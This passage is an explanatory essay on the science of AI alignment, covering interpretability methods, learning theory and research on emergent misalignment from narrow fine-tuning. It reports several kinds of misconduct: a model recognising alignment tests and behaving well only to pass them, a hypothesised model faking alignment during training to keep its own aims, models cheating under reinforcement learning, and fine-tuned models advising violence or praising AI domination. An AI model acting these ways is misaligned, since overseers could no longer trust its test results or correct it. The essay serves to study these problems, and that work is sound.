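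The resemblance may be less specific than this suggests, because scientists in almost every field disable parts of a system to see what happens. Sharkey allows that someone who sees interpretability as part of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic. *Management of substrate sensitive AI capabilities* agrees with him that interpretability has a paradigm, but calls that paradigm "causal–mechanistic" rather than tracing it to neuroscience. If Sharkey is right, interpretability has inherited some weak methods. Several of them failed to explain the MOS 6502 chip, and he himself says that neuroscientists have not got very far with the methods interpretability borrowed.

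Within this paradigm he distinguishes two "waves". In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers studied single neurons, mostly in networks that classify images. Sceptics doubted that such networks contained any structure a person could understand, so finding some was a contribution. By the end of the period researchers were treating "features", roughly the properties that a network detects, as its basic units. But many neurons responded to several unrelated things instead of matching one feature. Neuroscientists had known of similar cells in brains since perhaps 1998, so interpretability researchers could have read about this anomaly before they encountered it.

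The explanation that won most support was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose it has two neurons and has to keep track of three features. It can give each feature a direction, with 120 degrees between them:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

We read a feature by multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching component of the feature's direction and adding the products, counting a negative total as zero. If only A is present, A reads as 1 and the others as zero, which is correct. If A and B are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and each reads as only 0.5. So the scheme works well as long as features rarely occur together. But the first neuron changes with all three features, so anyone who studies it alone will find it confusing.

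The second wave began when researchers at Anthropic studied superposition in small networks in 2022 and sparse autoencoders soon followed as a way to undo it. Neuroscientists had used the underlying technique since 1996.

### Items that split and absorb one another

The second wave has produced its own anomalies. Sharkey thinks the worst is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Without one, it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found the right features, or all of them.

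One symptom is splitting. When researchers train an autoencoder with a larger dictionary, an item from the smaller one often divides into several. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an item for "bank". It may divide usefully into investment banks and river banks, or less usefully into items that respond to the word in any context. A larger dictionary can be expected to capture more detail, but splitting is awkward for the view that features are the network's basic units, because the number of units then depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

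Absorption is more worrying. An item that seems to respond to every word beginning with S may stay off for "short", because a separate item for "short" has taken over the job. The training process actually encourages this:

1. Suppose the network represents "begins with S" as a direction s and "is the word *short*" as a direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles. For the word "short", its activity is s + t.
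2. An autoencoder whose dictionary contains s and t has to switch on both, each with strength 1. A common training penalty adds up the strengths, which gives 2.
3. An autoencoder whose dictionary contains s and (s + t)/√2 can use the second item alone, with strength √2. The penalty is about 1.41.
4. Both describe the activity exactly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. Its item for "begins with S" stays off for "short".

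The penalty is meant to make dictionaries easier to interpret, but here it makes an item's apparent meaning wrong. Someone who relied on an item for deception, for example, could miss the kinds of deception that also had a more specific item in the dictionary.

The dictionaries are also unstable. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data, with different random starting values, often fewer than half of the items match, though common and clear ones tend to. The theorems that guarantee this kind of method will recover the true items apply only if those items point in sufficiently different directions, which is probably not the case in large language models. The survey advises researchers to present their findings as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features".

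Researchers have proposed several improved designs, which differ mainly in the rule for switching items on. Some approximate better with the same number of active items, but Barez and colleagues note that such gains do not reliably carry over to practical uses. This looks like the proliferation of partial fixes that Kuhn described.

### Results on practical tasks

In May 2024 Anthropic found a sparse autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models and amplified it. The model then mentioned the bridge in all its answers. The demonstration was memorable, and for about the next ten months many people used "interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders" interchangeably. But Anthropic had not compared the method with simply asking the model to talk about the bridge. By August 2024 critics were publicly complaining that autoencoders had no record of practical success to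 justify neglecting the alternatives.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) then tried to use autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They compared an ordinary probe, trained directly on the network's activity, with probes that could use only a few autoencoder items. The ordinary probe did better, especially on tricks unlike those in its training data. Sharkey calls this study the last straw, although he describes the practical results overall as mixed. On AxBench, a benchmark that includes tests of steering a model's behaviour, autoencoders did worse than simple alternatives, and no method that changed the model's internal activity beat a plain written instruction on the basic task. Other researchers have since reported that autoencoders can beat simple baselines.

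These comparisons are fair but narrow. A probe is probably the better choice for anyone who already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. But autoencoders were originally attractive because they might find things nobody had thought of, and neither test measured that. It is telling that opinion turned so quickly once the bad news came from a group that had invested heavily in the method, when earlier criticism was already available.

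### Taking the weights apart

Sharkey favours parameter decomposition as the repair, and works on it himself. The method divides up the weights that produce a network's activity, whereas an autoencoder describes the activity itself. If a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, it shouldn't need that part of its weights to answer a question about tax. The aim is to find parts that are each simple and that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input.

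In practice researchers write each table of weights, W, as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Given activity x, piece i outputs uᵢ(vᵢ·x), which is uᵢ scaled by how much of the direction vᵢ is present in x. If vᵢ·x is zero, deleting the piece doesn't change the output for that input. Sharkey expects decomposing W this way to prevent most splitting and absorption, because the pieces must add up to W, which limits how many specialised ones there can be. An autoencoder has no such limit and can keep acquiring more specific items.

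The method has improved quickly from a very limited start. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called the first version impractical because it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. They replaced it with one that worked on somewhat larger toy models. By April 2026, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) had decomposed a small but real language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The earlier version deleted random combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces to check that the output stayed the same. The new one searches for the combination whose deletion most harms the output, and trains the pieces so that the model withstands even that deletion. The pieces split less than the items found by rival methods and were about as easy to interpret. The team also used them to manually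 edit the part of the model that predicts emotions.

The largest network with random weights that Heap and colleagues tested was about a hundred times bigger than this one, and even that network was small by current standards. So parameter decomposition may still have anomalies that nobody has noticed in a network this small.

The novelty of parameter decomposition is also open to question. Most of Sharkey's argument for it reads just as well with "parameters" replaced by "activations". *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) gives this doubt some support by showing that a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what a layer does to its input, can be rewritten as a form of parameter decomposition. However, Sharkey's hopes depend on the pieces adding up to the network's weights, which a transcoder does not require. Even meeting this requirement does not guarantee that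 the network is understood, because a few understandable pieces and one enormous piece that nobody understands would also add up to the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues include a remainder for whatever their pieces leave out, and use a penalty to keep it small.

Modelling the computation seems to help. In a test where the true answers were known, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that a transcoder's items matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, against 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder, even though the autoencoder had the easier task of reproducing its own input. But transcoders still lose much of that computation. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced parts of an 18-layer model with transcoder reconstructions, and the model's top prediction changed on about half the prompts.

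### Crisis, or just complaining?

Interpretability researchers have been expressing discontent and debating fundamentals, as scientists do in the crises Kuhn described. This sign would be easier to trust if researchers in other branches of AI did the same.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, also had problems in 2026. Some reports attributed celebrated advances to test questions that had leaked into the training data, while other papers reported the opposite. Researchers continued to make progress without declaring a crisis. Whether researchers declare a crisis may depend as much on their habits as on the state of their field.

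The dispute is also partly about words. Many people who call interpretability pre-paradigmatic mean that it has no *good* paradigm for the questions that matter most, and Sharkey could agree with that. Distinguishing a pre-paradigmatic field from one in crisis is still useful, because a field in crisis has a definite failure to work on. Interpretability has at least one such failure, absorption, which can be written in four lines of algebra and which any new method can try to avoid. Alignment as a whole has no failure that definite, so "pre-paradigmatic" seems about right for it.

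### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful. They concede that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. But they see the beginnings of a theory, which they call learning mechanics, in five lines of research:

- simplified networks whose training one can solve exactly;
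- limits, such as infinitely wide networks, in which the mathematics becomes manageable;
- simple empirical laws, such as those that relate a model's average prediction error to its size and the computation spent on it;
- theories of training settings, which let engineers tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one;
- patterns that recur across very different networks and tasks.

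A tiny example shows what solving a network exactly means. Take a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and has to learn to multiply by m. Let s = ab, and start with a and b small and equal. If training reduces half the squared error, (s − m)²/2, in very small steps, then

ds/dt = 2s(m − s).

While s is tiny, it barely changes. It then climbs steeply and levels off at m. Starting from s₀, it reaches half of m at time ln(m/s₀ − 1)/(2m). With s₀ = 0.001, this is about 3.5 for m = 1 and 1.9 for m = 2, so stronger patterns are learned first. One can therefore derive a long plateau, a sudden improvement and an order of learning from the training rule alone.

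Large networks also improve suddenly. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding that induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue repeated sequences, form abruptly early in training. The cause may not be the same as in the example, which can only learn to multiply by a number.

Simon and colleagues say the finished theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. By "fundamental" they mean that its assumptions should eventually follow from a description of the training process. "Humble" matters most for safety, because it requires researchers to state where the theory fails. The bridge engineers of the 1930s had a theory that met several of the other six standards, but nobody had stated that it covered only static loads.

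Biderman and colleagues think the field is still far from a scientific theory of AI. They propose to measure progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a model's properties before its training ends, intervening when training is going wrong, and designing a training process that reliably produces the desired properties. Developers can already predict average error well, but they can do much less for bias, robustness or safety. Biderman and colleagues add that accurate forecasts are not enough, because one can fit a curve to past training runs without knowing what causes the trend.

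Even a successful learning mechanics would leave out much of what alignment researchers want to know. Simon and colleagues expect it to describe broad statistics of learning and to predict average behaviour rather than guarantee worst-case behaviour. They also expect it to break down for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks. But someone deciding whether to release a model may care about one rare behaviour in one unusual situation. Similarly, Carnot's formula limits the efficiency of every heat engine but can't be used to predict which boiler will burst. Simon and colleagues hope to help alignment indirectly by giving interpretability a firmer foundation, much as physics does for biology.

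### The case for carrying on without one

The argument for doing without a theory begins with the fact that training on human feedback has worked fairly well without one. Researchers developed it by trying it, seeing what went wrong and adjusting it, rather than by deriving it from first principles. Even people who worry about alignment say the results have been good. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger (2025) called most large language models of the time "pretty well aligned".

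*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) defends this way of working with a case from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Interpretability researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

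The researchers did not need a theory of deep learning for that, or even a definition of a feature. They had a specific problem, a fairly crude tool and a measurement that changed. It is a good example of what experiment can do. Without the extra check, a rate of zero would have looked like a success. But 8 per cent is not necessarily the true rate either, since the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness and may have changed other things as well.

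### Failures that nobody can safely wait for

Opponents of relying on experiment alone accept that it has worked so far, but they doubt that the conditions that made it work will last.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities begin to generalise very widely while its alignment does not. If he is right, many of the properties that developers had checked beforehand would no longer hold, and success before the turn would be poor evidence of success after it. His prediction concerns systems that did not exist when he made it, and it is hard to see what observation before the turn would count against it, so it is as difficult to dismiss as to rely on.

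Hubinger makes a more testable version of the argument. Developers can improve a model by trial and error as long as people can recognise its mistakes and check whether a change in training fixes them. Once a model does things too complicated for people to judge, developers can't tell whether a change has helped. In November 2025, he thought this had not yet happened. The misbehaviour developers had seen was easy to recognise, partly because models tended to write out their bad reasoning in plain words. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, similarly says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that alignment is still "on easy mode" while models are not really superhuman.

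Hubinger worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Money and influence help with almost any such task, so the training could favour models that seek them. A model with aims of its own would then have a reason to behave well during training, to keep those aims. After that, training that rewards only results would have nothing to correct. In early 2024 he put the chance that this leads to catastrophe at 20 to 25 per cent. In late 2025 he still considered it the most concerning possibility, and thought developers had barely begun to encounter it.

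A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* replied that experience does bear on the hard part. Developers have built highly capable systems that have not turned out to be the ruthless optimisers some early arguments implied intelligence would produce. This is real evidence, but its weight depends on whether future training resembles past training, and Hubinger's main worry is that it won't.

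A network's performance on its training data is not enough to infer how it computes its answers. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that two networks can perform equally well on that data while working in quite different ways. Suppose two networks judge whether the brackets in a formula match. One checks that each bracket has its own partner, with the opening bracket first, while the other only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. If every faulty formula in the training data has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, both networks will judge all the training examples correctly, but only the second will accept ")(".

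More testing gives only limited assurance about how a model will behave. If a model passes all n tests, and the tests are a fair sample of how people will use it, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After passing 10,000 tests, a model that handles a million requests a day could still fail 300 times a day, which may be acceptable if the failures are bad poems but not if they are more serious. If the model can recognise a test, the sample is no longer fair. A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when tested would both show no failures, so the result would give no evidence about which of the two was being tested.

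The same goes for repairs. Biderman and colleagues recall that when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied without changing the model, so anyone who knew about the added words could see that the repair was superficial. When developers instead retrain a model until it stops misbehaving, they have no such clue, and may not be able to tell whether they have changed its aims or only its behaviour on the cases they checked.

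The disagreement is mainly about which failures will appear early, visibly and without intolerable harm, and less about whether experiments are valuable. The Cornish way of improving engines should work on failures of that kind in AI too. For the rest, developers need some basis for predicting what a training process will produce before they run it. Hubinger asks for this and proposes a largely experimental way to get it: build models with known flaws, learn when training generalises badly in cases that people can check, and apply the lessons where they can't. This basis would not have to be a deep theory. But Du Fay's successors were also following a rule drawn from many successes in checkable cases when they insulated their jars, where the rule didn't hold, so someone would still have to work out where the new rules stop applying.

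## Emergent misalignment: a result that was not foreseen

Developers often fine-tune a language model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They expect this to change how the model does one task and little else, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. But early in 2025, researchers found that a model they had trained to write insecure code also began to recommend crimes and praise Nazi ideology. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

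### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The result came from Truthful AI, an AI safety organisation that Owain Evans started in Berkeley. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), his team had been studying how much language models understand about themselves. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the finding in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and Nature published an article with further experiments in January 2026.

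The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant replies with code that has a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant's code also lets everyone on the computer read and change the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as one would expect.

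The team then asked the fine-tuned model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or how to make money quickly. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it answered that AIs should enslave humans. It advised a user who was tired of their husband to consider a hitman. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of its answers to eight such questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 per cent with GPT-4.1, a newer model.

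The eight questions make the effect look larger than it usually is, because the team picked them for bringing out interesting behaviour. As Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, GPT-4o's rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions that the team had chosen in advance. That is still far too high for a model that people might ask for advice.

The team used three controls to narrow down the cause. They fine-tuned one model on secure code and another to comply with harmful requests (jailbreaking). They trained a third on the same insecure code, but in its examples the users asked for insecure code, for instance for educational purposes. None of the three showed similar misalignment. The third control is the most informative because only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed.

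### Who was surprised?

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the result. In his announcement, quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, Evans explained that these researchers judged how surprising each item on a long list of possible experimental results would be. The list included the real results, which the researchers did not expect.

The survey is weaker evidence than it sounds. Evans called it "a little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, and he does not seem to have published the number of respondents or their ratings. The article in Nature does not mention it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by another group, says the survey demonstrates an "alarming gap" in researchers' understanding, which is a strong conclusion to draw without published numbers.

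Some people on Twitter replied that they had expected the result. *On Emergent Misalignment* argues that most of them were misremembering what they used to think. We can't check, because they hadn't written down their forecasts. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted the result.

Nature's referees also disagreed about whether the result was surprising. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one calls the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another says it isn't surprising, because earlier research had found that a single direction in models' internal activity governs whether they refuse a request. This referee argues that narrow training could therefore switch off refusals on every subject at once.

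If fine-tuning had merely switched off refusals, as the second referee suggested, GPT-4o should have become more willing to help with harmful requests. The jailbroken model did become more willing, without turning malicious, but the models trained on insecure code usually still refused. The team had already reported this comparison and pointed to it in its reply. The referee had found a plausible explanation for a different result, which is easy to do when one already knows that something odd has happened.

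Like the Leyden jar, emergent misalignment was an anomaly because it broke a working rule that most people shared, although no theory of fine-tuning had ruled it out. One such surprise is weak evidence that a field lacks the theory it needs, since sciences with excellent theories have surprises too. It would be more worrying if researchers studied the first case for a year or two and still could not predict the next one.

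### A character that was already there

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character, or "persona", that the model could already represent. Language models learn from text by all kinds of authors, and predicting the next word is easier with some idea of who is writing. Someone who keeps handing over flawed code without a warning is probably careless or malicious. If training makes the model write more like such a person, the change may extend to every subject.

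On this account, the educational control matters because, with it, insecure code is almost no evidence that the assistant is malicious. Suppose a malicious assistant is L times as likely as a decent one to give the answer in each example. After n examples, the odds that the assistant is malicious have grown by a factor of Lⁿ. If the odds start at one to a million and L is 10, they are even after six examples. But if the user has asked for insecure code to teach a class, a decent assistant would write it too, so L is about 1 and the odds barely change.

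This is only an analogy. If it were literally true, 6,000 examples would make malice certain, and GPT-4o would have answered every question maliciously instead of a fifth of them.

A team at OpenAI found more direct evidence by using sparse autoencoders to look inside the fine-tuned models. According to Betley and colleagues, the team found a feature that it called a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on inputs unrelated to code.

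The persona account also predicts that the subject of the training examples should hardly matter, as long as the answers suggest a bad character. This has held up well. Other researchers trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Betley and colleagues even used lists of numbers. They told a model to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and trained GPT-4o on the sequences alone, which often contained numbers like 666 and 911. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers after this training, but hardly ever after training on numbers from a model with ordinary instructions.

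In the numbers experiment, the team also found that the effect was strongest when questions had the same format as the training data, which the account does not obviously predict. Similarly, models trained on insecure code misbehaved more when they had to answer in Python code. People don't usually become nastier when asked to write in a different format, so if these models have a character, whether it appears depends on surprisingly superficial things.

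Another prediction is that the character should exist before the fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on a model with 14 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba:

1. He had the model write a reply, then fed it the same reply twice, once with a note that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once with a note that the speaker was careful.
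2. The words were identical, so any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from what it had been told about the speaker. He summarised the differences with four directions, out of 5,120 dimensions.
3. He repeated this for four subjects, including code and medicine. The four sets of directions overlapped by about 51 per cent, where random sets would overlap by less than 0.1 per cent.
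4. He then fine-tuned the model while continually removing these directions from its activity. The rate of misaligned answers, which was otherwise 27.7 per cent, fell to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference.
5. When he added the directions to a model that had never had any bad training, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers became misaligned.

Nadaf also tested the persona account against a rival, on which broad misalignment is a side effect of many small changes that each serve the narrow task. The two accounts imply different results when a fixed amount of bad data is spread over more subjects. This should weaken the effect on the rival account, but strengthen it if the data are evidence about a character, because more varied evidence is stronger. Bad data from four subjects together produced more misalignment than he could explain by adding their separate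 effects and allowing for the variety of the data.

These results support the persona account, with two serious qualifications. First, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may be part of the reason it did not become misaligned. Second, Nadaf could not reproduce the effect of the educational control in the model's answers. His models trained on plain insecure code were misaligned 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. He found a small difference in the expected direction in the first step of training, but it had disappeared from the answers by the end. This control was originally the best reason to believe the persona account, so its failure here matters, even in a single fairly small model.

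Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the persona account may describe a correlation at a high level rather than a mechanism. They found that a model's internal activity as it read each test question before fine-tuning could account for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards. Some questions are therefore more likely from the start to draw harmful answers after fine-tuning, which the idea of a single persona taking over does not explain by itself.

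Domingues and colleagues write that the cause of emergent misalignment "remains contested". Besides the persona account, they list explanations based on the intent or context that the data imply, and others based on the training process. These explanations make competing predictions, but their supporters have tested them on different models, data and training methods, so the results can't show which is right. People studying electricity in the 1730s had a similar difficulty.

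### Two models out of twelve

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, where it worked, and on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. They fine-tuned each downloadable model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, starting from different random values, and compared how the fine-tuned models completed 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, among the largest at 235 billion and 671 billion weights, showed a significant difference both times. Three others showed it once, and seven never did.

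"Two out of twelve" makes the effect sound rarer than the data justify. One of the two successes showed a difference of 1.02 on a ten-point scale in its weaker run. A version of the 671-billion-weight model showed a larger difference, 1.34, but didn't count as a success because the result was not statistically significant. Insecure code is also a weak trigger in small models. Other researchers have used bad advice to produce the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights.

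The same experiments led to a dispute about prevention. Most of the affected models became misaligned only after they had learned most of what they would learn about insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped training early enough to avoid misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. Betley and colleagues had studied another model and concluded that the skill and the misalignment were too intertwined for early stopping to work. They could both be right about the models they studied, but then someone with a new model would not know which result to rely on.

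Measurement adds to the uncertainty. Usually another language model acts as judge, scoring each answer from 0 to 100, and coherent answers that score below 30 count as misaligned. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) graded one set of answers in several ways. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. Scores on the threshold probably matter so much because judges tend to give round numbers. Nadaf noticed that his judge used only about ten different scores, so the rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score.

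Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unusual data. They found that 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52 per cent after training on toilet humour. Evans, replying to an earlier version of the toilet humour experiment, wrote that fine-tuning on ordinary data can cause 1 to 2 per cent misaligned answers on these tests. If that holds for this model too, the unusual content of the data accounts for about 2.5 to 5 percentage points.

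Figures like these don't cast doubt on the result for GPT-4.1, where the rate was about 50 per cent, but they make weaker results hard to interpret. The most misaligned of the downloadable models in the original study gave bad answers only 6 per cent of the time, which is close to the rate that toilet humour can produce. However, Domingues and colleagues compared harmful training data with harmless answers to the same questions across eight models. The harmless versions produced almost no misalignment, so the effect depends on what the training data contains.

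A defender of the persona account could say, perhaps correctly, that odd tastes also suggest an odd character. But if the account can explain results from harmless data this easily, it is hard to say which data would count against it, and a developer with a new dataset needs to know that beforehand.

Even the overall rate of bad behaviour may be the wrong thing to explain. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate differed considerably in which kinds they showed. An earlier study had found that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to give directly harmful recommendations. If personas explain these patterns, more than one persona must be involved.

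### Forecasting the damage before training

By 2026, researchers had a catalogue of cases and a favourite explanation. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether anyone could use this knowledge to predict new cases. They assembled more than 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, flattery and resisting shutdown. Each question is whether fine-tuning a certain model on certain data will increase the rate of a certain failure more than harmless fine-tuning would.

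To find the answers, they fine-tuned the models and gave them multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each. The final test covered 426 cases, each combining a model and a dataset that the forecasters had not seen results for. The failure became more common in 95 of them (22 per cent), so someone who always answered "no" would be right 78 per cent of the time.

For this reason Chen and colleagues mainly scored forecasters on how well they ranked the cases. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a random one of the 95 cases in which the failure appeared than to a random one of the 331 in which it did not. Always saying "no" scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and perfect ranking scores 1.

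| Forecaster | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| The model that is about to be fine-tuned | 0.45 |
| 17 leading models, prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on earlier results | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four extra numbers | 0.79 |
| A simple formula using the same four numbers | 0.80 |

There are 95 × 331 = 31,445 such pairs. Guessing would order about 15,700 of them correctly, the best directly prompted model about 20,500, and the formula about 25,200.

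The prompted models were recent ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their training data presumably included material about emergent misalignment, and their prompts included a hundred of the training examples in each case. This information was evidently not enough for them to predict which narrow data would have broad effects.

Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem into four numbers:

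- **How often this failure appeared** in earlier experiments on other data and weaker models.
- **How strongly the data push towards this failure.** An AI agent reads the training data and reports on what is wrong with them, and a second step rates how coherent and deliberate the push is.
- **How broadly the data push towards misbehaviour.** This is the highest of the previous ratings across all 16 failures.
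- **How often the model already chose the misaligned answer** before fine-tuning.

The formula is a logistic regression, with weights that Chen and colleagues fitted to 2,336 earlier results. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products, and converts the total s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The formula relies almost entirely on the third number, how broadly the data push. Differences between datasets affected the outcome more than differences between models or between kinds of failure, so a forecaster that reads the data carefully has a large advantage. The model's earlier behaviour was almost no help, and forecasts based on it alone scored 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

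The gap is more likely to come from the agent answering a better question than from the amount of reading, because the agent typically sampled only 100 to 200 examples itself. Once GPT-5.6 Sol had the four numbers, it ranked the cases nearly as well as the formula, but its probabilities were poor. Its average squared error was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the formula and 0.173 for answering "22 per cent" every time.

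The score of 0.80 is less certain than a test with 426 cases suggests, because the cases came from 27 fine-tuned models and nine datasets, six of which were versions of one collection of conversations, some with different amounts of flattery mixed in. Chen and colleagues got about the same score when they divided the models and datasets at random, which is reassuring. However, a multiple-choice answer is only a rough guide to behaviour in conversation. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove risky examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in longer, open-ended tests.

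The formula could not have predicted the original result. Its most useful number depends on the discovery that narrow data can bring out a broadly bad persona, and its weights come from experiments nobody would have run before that discovery. It also forecasts only the failures that someone has thought to list.

### Are ordinary AI experiments easier to predict?

If all AI experiments were equally unpredictable, failing to forecast emergent misalignment would reveal little about alignment in particular. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked experts on language technology which of two research ideas would do better in tests. The experts were right about 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while a language model fine-tuned on past results was right about 64 per cent of the time on the same pairs. Chen and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that language models can match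 or exceed people at such forecasts.

Newer models can forecast some experiments without extra training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 proposed changes to programs that do tasks such as identifying dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. They gave five leading models each program, its score and the proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 per cent of the changes. Its predictions accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in the results.

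All five models underestimated large changes. The best predicted only about 60 per cent of a change's true size, whereas GPT-4 had overestimated effects in social science. The five models also did much better on some tasks than on others. Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in programs that detect toxic comments, but only 39 per cent in those for dog breeds.

So leading models seem to have useful intuitions about ordinary engineering but not about the side effects of fine-tuning. The comparison is rough, because the engineering study used newer models and its task was probably easier. Half of the proposed changes were meant to make the score worse, and a model may have been able to recognise them. Neither study included human forecasters, so they don't show whether alignment researchers, who now know far more than they did when Evans surveyed them, could forecast better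 than the models. One way to find out is to fine-tune models on new datasets and have researchers forecast the results before seeing them.

If researchers also scored near 0.5, their surprise in 2025 would look like a lasting gap in understanding rather than one unlucky guess. Even a good score would leave part of that gap. The formula already ranks cases fairly well, but it doesn't explain why broadly bad data change a model's behaviour, so researchers can't use it to derive where the relationship will stop holding. Chen and colleagues tested it only on models trained to imitate about a thousand examples.

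Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at a task, and these models sometimes learn to cheat. Anthropic found that learning to cheat could lead to broad misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce this with publicly available models and tools. The models consistently learned to cheat, and they then showed extreme misalignment on some tests, but not at consistently high rates. Nobody has shown that a forecaster fitted to imitation could have predicted which tests would reveal extreme misalignment.

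## Temperature and deception: measuring before there is a theory

A change in how researchers grade a model's answers can more than triple its measured rate of misalignment. With a good theory of misalignment, researchers would know which figure to trust, but they need trustworthy figures to develop one. People who studied heat in the eighteenth century faced the same problem. By the 1840s, their successors had solved it and had thermometers that agreed to within a fraction of a degree, although physicists had not yet settled what heat was.

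### Does mercury expand evenly?

A mercury thermometer shows how far mercury has risen in a glass tube. Converting that height into a temperature requires assuming that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. To check this directly, one would have to warm the mercury one degree at a time and measure each rise, which requires a thermometer one already trusts.

The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means to do with laws). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's book of the same name, states the problem in general terms. We want to know a quantity X that we can't observe, so we observe another quantity Y and apply a law, X = f(Y). To test the law, we would already have to know X, in which case we wouldn't need the law.

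The choice of liquid makes a large difference to a thermometer's reading. Suppose we fill one thermometer with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water. We mark each 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and divide the space between the marks into 100 equal degrees. This calibration makes them agree at 0 and 100, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

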